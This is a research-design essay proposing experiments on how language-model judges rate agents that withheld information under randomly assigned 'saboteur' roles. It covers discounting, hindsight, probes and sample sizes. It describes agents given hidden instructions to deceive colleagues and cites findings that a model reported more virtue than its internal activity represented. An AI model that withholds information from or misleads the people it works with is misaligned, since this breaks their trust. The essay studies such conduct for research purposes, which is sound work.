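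The placebo role shows how far opinions move when a judge learns any role at all. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a similar control. They asked Google's Gemma 4 12B to explain why an employee had or had not reported colleagues for misleading customers. After reading a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers, compared with at most 1% without the sentence. When the added sentence was instead about moving an armchair, and of the same length, the model named a hostile motive in 0% to 7% of its answers.

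A fair judge would give the same answer whether it learned the role early or late, because it ends up with the same information. For a language model, learning the role "afterwards" has to mean learning it in a later turn of the conversation, so in the third condition the judge should write a first impression before it learns the role.

### What the judges answer

The main measures are trait ratings, a prediction and a choice of partner. Each judge gives only one of these, so that one answer cannot influence another.

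For the trait ratings, the judge scores the speaker's honesty, caution and loyalty from 1 to 7 and estimates the probability that the speaker is deceptive. The prompt has to define "deceptive" as having a tendency to mislead or withhold information regardless of orders. Otherwise, a judge might use the word to mean only that the speaker had orders to deceive. In a separate run, the judge says whether the reply was acceptable, which keeps its judgment of the act separate from its judgment of the agent.

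The judge predicts how likely a speaker that held back as a saboteur is to hold back again if it draws the loyal role next time. With the example's values, a fair judge would say 33%, compared with 43% for a speaker that had already held back as a loyal player. A prediction is less ambiguous than a trait word such as "evasive", which can describe either what an agent did under orders or what it will do without them.

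The judge chooses a partner, either the speaker or a stranger from a pool with a known share of open agents, and a new coin toss decides everyone's orders. Varying that share shows where the judge's preference changes, which gives a rough estimate of the probability it acts on without asking it for a number. A fair judge should consider the former saboteur 43% likely to be open and the loyal speaker 19% likely. If 30% of the pool is open, it would therefore prefer the former saboteur to a stranger, but a stranger to the loyal speaker.

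### The conclusion that a judge's own answers imply

The judges might assume different probabilities from those in the example, so the inputs to the probability formula have to come from other runs of the same model. These runs estimate how common deceptive agents are, and how likely deceptive and open agents are to hold back in each role. They have to be asked about a kind of conduct, such as withholding findings when a colleague asks for them, because the probability of any exact sentence is close to zero.

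Suppose a model estimates that 90 of 100 deceptive saboteurs would hold back, and 60 of 100 open ones. For loyal players, it says 40 and 10. If it also thinks that half of all agents are deceptive, its answers imply a 60% chance that the saboteur is deceptive (90 in 150) and an 80% chance for the loyal player (40 in 50). The experimenter can compare these implied probabilities, I, with the ones the model states after reading the transcript, S:

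E = (S_saboteur − S_loyal) − (I_saboteur − I_loyal)

If the model puts both speakers at 80%, E is 0 − (−20), or 20 percentage points. By the model's own assumptions, its estimate for the saboteur is 20 points too harsh relative to its estimate for the loyal player. A model that is equally generous to everyone, with each probability ten points too low, still has an E of zero.

The calculation matters because the judge's assumptions affect even which player it is fair to think worse of. Suppose instead that the model estimates that 90 of 100 deceptive saboteurs would hold back, but only 30 of 100 open ones, because most open agents would disobey the order. For loyal players, its estimates are 20 and 10. The implied probability that a player who held back is deceptive is now 75% for the saboteur and 67% for the loyal player. A worse opinion of the saboteur would be fair, even though a coin flip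 assigned the role.

The experimenter can distinguish two errors that could produce the same E by asking some judges one more question. Before these judges read any transcript, the experimenter tells them only that a coin flip made an agent a saboteur, and asks how likely that agent is to be deceptive. Their estimate should match the one they give for agents in general. If it is higher, they have treated the role as a trait, since the agent has not yet done anything. The experimenter should also ask judges how the agent got its orders, because some of Jennings's readers misunderstood the random assignment.

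Vitali and Banaji provide the closest precedent for this method, but they asked for all the quantities in one conversation, and the order of the questions changed the answers. This effect was larger in both language models than in people. Separate runs avoid order effects but can make the answers inconsistent with each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for this inconsistency by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss at the odds a model has stated. For example, a model that gives one team a 60% chance of winning and its only opponent 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together will return exactly $1. Models often gave inconsistent odds across separate conversations, while the stronger ones were mostly consistent within a single conversation.

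The experiment should therefore take its main result from separate runs and repeat the questions in one conversation as a check. A model that is consistent only in the single conversation can apply the rules of probability when its earlier figures are in the conversation, but may not do so when it writes a note about a colleague. Model size may matter too, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their estimates more closely in line with the theorem.

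Trait ratings need a different calculation, because they are positions on a scale rather than probabilities. For essays, Jennings assumes that a writer with attitude a, under pressure of strength s to defend position p, will on average express a position of

μ = a(1 − s) + ps

When s, the strength of the pressure, is 0, writers express their own attitudes, and when it is 1, they express the assigned one. Under the model, a half-hearted performance under strong pressure is evidence of the opposite attitude. If a writer is assigned a position of 2 on a scale from −4 to 4 but writes an essay at 1, a fair reader infers an attitude of −0.72 when the pressure is strong (s = 0.75) and 0.56 when it is weak (s = 0.25). A second transcript, in which the speaker misleads its colleagues only half-heartedly, would test whether judges similarly treat the speaker's reluctance as evidence that it doesn't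 want to mislead them.

### Interpreting the results

The table assumes that the judge's own answers imply a better opinion of the saboteur, as in the example:

| Interpretation | Opinion of a saboteur before it speaks | Opinions after the same reply | Choice of partner after a new draw | Estimate of how easy the role was to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper discounting | Same as of a loyal player | Saboteur better, by the implied amount | Favours the former saboteur | Accurate |
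| Role neglect | Same | No difference | No preference | Accurate |
| Role treated as a trait | Worse | Saboteur worse than implied | Avoids the former saboteur, if the error is large | Accurate |
| Hindsight | Same | May look like proper discounting | May look like proper discounting | Too high for whichever role the judge has learned |

Many results may fall between the first two rows, with a difference that is in the right direction but too small. The judge would then be discounting too little, as critics said the Castro readers did. A judge can also make two of these errors at once, for example by treating the role as a trait and then exaggerating how obvious it had been.

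Hindsight should be measured separately, because a judge can be fair about character and still exaggerate how easy the role was to guess. In the experiment, judges who learn the role late estimate what a judge without that information would have thought. The correct answer is the role-unknown group's actual estimate. Suppose that group puts the chance that the speaker is a saboteur at 73%. If judges who have learned that the speaker was a saboteur guess that the group said 90%, and those who have learned that it was loyal guess 50%, both have exaggerated how much the reply revealed about the role.

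The early and late conditions could also differ because the judge interpreted the reply differently when it had already been told the role, as Snyder and Frankel's viewers seem to have done with the silent film. Asking each judge how evasive the reply itself was would help detect this.

If ratings also differ between the placebo and role-unknown conditions, merely mentioning a role has some effect. The experimenter should then compare the saboteur and loyal labels with each other and with the placebo labels, not only with the absence of a label.

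### A version with known dispositions

The design so far tests whether a judge is consistent with its own assumptions. To test whether those assumptions are accurate, the experimenter has to create agents whose dispositions are known. Half of the agents could receive a hidden instruction to share what they know whenever they can, and the other half to keep it to themselves. Each agent keeps this instruction from game to game, while a coin flip decides its orders in each game. Although the instruction comes from a prompt, it lasts when the role changes, so it works as a disposition for anyone dealing with the agent.

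The experimenter then runs many games and counts how often each kind of agent holds back in each role. These counts replace the judge's guesses in the formula and give the correct probability for any reply of that kind. If the experimenter tells the judges that half of the agents received each instruction, a judge can still go wrong by misjudging how strongly the orders affect agents, which is Ross's fundamental attribution error, or by reasoning badly from correct assumptions. Comparing the judge's estimates with the counts identifies the first error, and comparing its conclusion with its estimates identifies the second.

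A pilot would have to confirm that orders to deceive do not completely override the hidden instructions. If they did, a saboteur's reply would contain no evidence about its disposition. The main transcript should use a reply that both kinds of agent gave in both roles.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to other decisions, with known correct probabilities and fixed payoffs. With fixed payoffs, the choice of partner would also have a correct answer. If an open partner earns the judge ten points and a deceptive one earns nothing, the judge should choose the candidate more likely to be open.

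### Controls and sample size

Each prompt needs many runs to measure how often a model contradicts itself when the role stays the same. The experiment should also use perhaps 20 paraphrases of the transcript, each tested in every condition. Otherwise the result might depend on one phrase, such as "I'd rather not".

The test should rotate names, speaking positions and the order of the options. Names and speaking positions both affected the outcome in Costa and Vicente's Mafia games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that a model's chance of choosing the best action depended on whether the prompt labelled that action "A" or "B". Without rotation, a preference for the letter A could look like trust in whichever agent had that label.

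The judges should come from several model families, and the experimenter should record which model wrote the transcript. If the judges also write free descriptions of the speaker, coders should read each description in full, without knowing the speaker's role, and decide whether it attributes the reply to character, orders or both. Counting words like "subtle" would repeat the weakness of the Avalon analysis. A language model can do some of the coding if people check it. Wu and Shi used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to code the motives that people and Gemma had mentioned, and its results for the human answers correlated at 0.91 with the original researchers' figures.

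The number of judgements depends on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. Suppose that 10% of judges reject the speaker as a partner in one condition and 20% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

independent judgements, or roughly 200. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Testing whether the effect of the role itself differs by ten points between the early and late conditions takes about 400 in each group, because it compares two differences.

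The main design has seven groups: one without a role, two that are told the role early, two that are told it late and two with placebo roles. With 200 judgements per group for each of the three main measures, the design requires 4,200 runs per model. That is feasible, since Pires and colleagues gave each of their models 43,200 prompts.

It is easier to collect many answers than independent ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between lines of reasoning. If that share is ρ and an experimenter takes m answers from each line, n answers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five answers per line and ρ = 0.5, 200 answers are equivalent to about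 67. Each judge should therefore start afresh, and the analysis should treat answers to the same paraphrase as related.

### Models that know the experiments

Language models' training data probably includes accounts of the Castro essays, the quiz game and the fundamental attribution error. A model that discounts too little might be imitating the people in those accounts. Another model might excuse the speaker too readily because it has learned that people give situations too little weight.

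Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models imitate people's loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B how people in an experiment had responded to a series of coin-toss bets and then offered the models the same bets. Both models were more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse people. The stated size of the experiment, 43 or 10,583 people, made no significant difference.

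In a further test, the models read a summary of one of three scientific papers. After reading that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily. After reading about a ratio of 1.07, its ratio was 1.04. The first paper described loss aversion as a bias, but GPT-4o still adopted it. However, the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided", so they may just have been following instructions. The summaries were in the prompt, and a paper that a model read during training may have much less influence. The results show that reported behaviour can influence a model's choices, but not how much of any bias in ordinary use comes from imitation.

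In August 2026, replications of classic experiments showed that naming the experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but followed it in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the model conformed in 39% of trials with the named prompt. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

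The proposed experiment should therefore avoid materials from the classic studies and never mention attribution or bias in its main version. A second version could name the fundamental attribution error, to measure how much the name adds. An effect that appears only in that version would show how agents respond to the label, not how they ordinarily judge each other. New wording can't rule out imitation completely, because a model may still recognise the test's structure.

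### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also agree with people about someone's character while explaining the person's conduct differently. Wu and Dreher (2026) found this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated Dr Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales, and Wu and Dreher compared the models' ratings with published data from two groups of 125 and 742 people.

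The table shows how ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group:

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanted to do their duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

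People and models both rated Dr Bauer more favourably for reporting the fraud. Every model also rated Dr Bauer as more motivated to help others, but people on average did not. People rated Dr Bauer as more likely to want to harm the colleague, while the models' ratings of this motive showed no consistent change. Because there were so few people, the average change in their ratings for helping others is uncertain by about half a point either way, but even the smallest increase among the models lies outside that range.

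A high correlation can hide such differences. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of the smaller group, yet the model rated Dr Bauer almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) and for going to a newspaper (4.08). The correlation was calculated from only four averages, one for each course of action.

Dr Bauer is fictitious and has no true motives, so people's motive ratings can't serve as a standard of accuracy. The models' more charitable reading could be the fairer one. The study does show that a single rating of character leaves out much of what a judge has concluded. In the proposed experiment, a judge might find the saboteur and the loyal player equally trustworthy but attribute one reply to orders and the other to caution. The judges should therefore rate possible reasons for the reply as well as the speaker's overall character.

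Wu and Dreher also warn that repeated answers from one model are samples from a single system, not separate respondents. Two hundred runs can show precisely how GPT-4o judges the evasive reply, but little about how other models would judge it. Some models' ratings may also vary too little on a given scale to show a difference. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings did not vary at all among its simulated respondents when Dr Bauer reported to the hospital or the regulator. The evasive reply has to be ambiguous enough, so that most ratings stay away from the ends of the scale.

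### Whether stated probabilities drive the judgement

The most serious objection to the design is that a model's stated probabilities may have little to do with how it forms an opinion. It might produce the figure "60 in 100" because such figures are common in similar texts, and form its view of the speaker in some other way. A gap between the conclusion it states and the one its probabilities imply would then show only that two kinds of answer disagree. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on a philosophical account in which a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across contexts and used in decisions. A single verbal report cannot establish all four.

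Several findings support the objection. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but still acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studied a game with hidden information and found that tests on isolated positions overstated models' performance in actual play by 28 points for one seat and 41 for another. A judge might likewise give good answers to careful questions about an agent and then ignore those answers when choosing a partner.

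Wu and Shi looked for a related mismatch between a model's internal activity and its ratings. Following up the story of Dr Bauer, they trained linear probes to detect four motives in Gemma 4 12B. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly the model represents something. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive outright and 0 to texts that state an opposing one. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital, concern for others had a probe reading of 0.05 but a rating of 0.79, and duty had a reading of 0.69 and a rating of 1.18. The two measures did not differ significantly for self-interest or the wish to harm.

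The model thus seems to have reported more virtue than it represented internally, but not to have hidden a representation of malice. A probe detects only the signal it was trained to find, so a low reading does not prove that the model had no other information about the motive. This inflation would cancel out of E if it raised both speakers' ratings equally, but not if it raised only the ratings of loyal players.

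Other evidence suggests that stated probabilities are useful, at least in capable models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a medical decision. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, the model used information that the probability didn't reflect. The decisions did contain such information, but only a small amount in the strongest models.

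Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including identifying the wolf in a game of Werewolf. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. They inferred a single degree of belief from all but one of a model's answers and used it to predict the remaining one. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models changed their decisions when the same payoffs were presented as a bet rather than as penalties for two kinds of error. But the Werewolf questions concerned a player's hidden role, and a model might be less consistent about an agent's character.

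The choice of partner partly answers the objection, because it shows how a judge acts on its opinion. If a judge's choices match the probabilities implied by its answers but its trait ratings do not, the ratings are probably a poor guide to the agent's reputation in practice. If its choices match the trait ratings instead, the stated probabilities probably do not drive its judgement, and E should carry less weight. *BASIL* (2025), which uses similar questions to study models' tendency to agree with users, makes no claims about internal states and examines only whether the stated estimates follow the rules of probability.

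A judge's choice may reflect more than its beliefs. It may pick a former saboteur to seem fair, or avoid one because the word "saboteur" is still in the prompt. This objection is weaker for the version with known dispositions, because the correct probabilities come from counting what agents did. If judges repeatedly lose points by avoiding former saboteurs who are no more deceptive than the available strangers, they are making a mistake, whatever numbers they give when asked.
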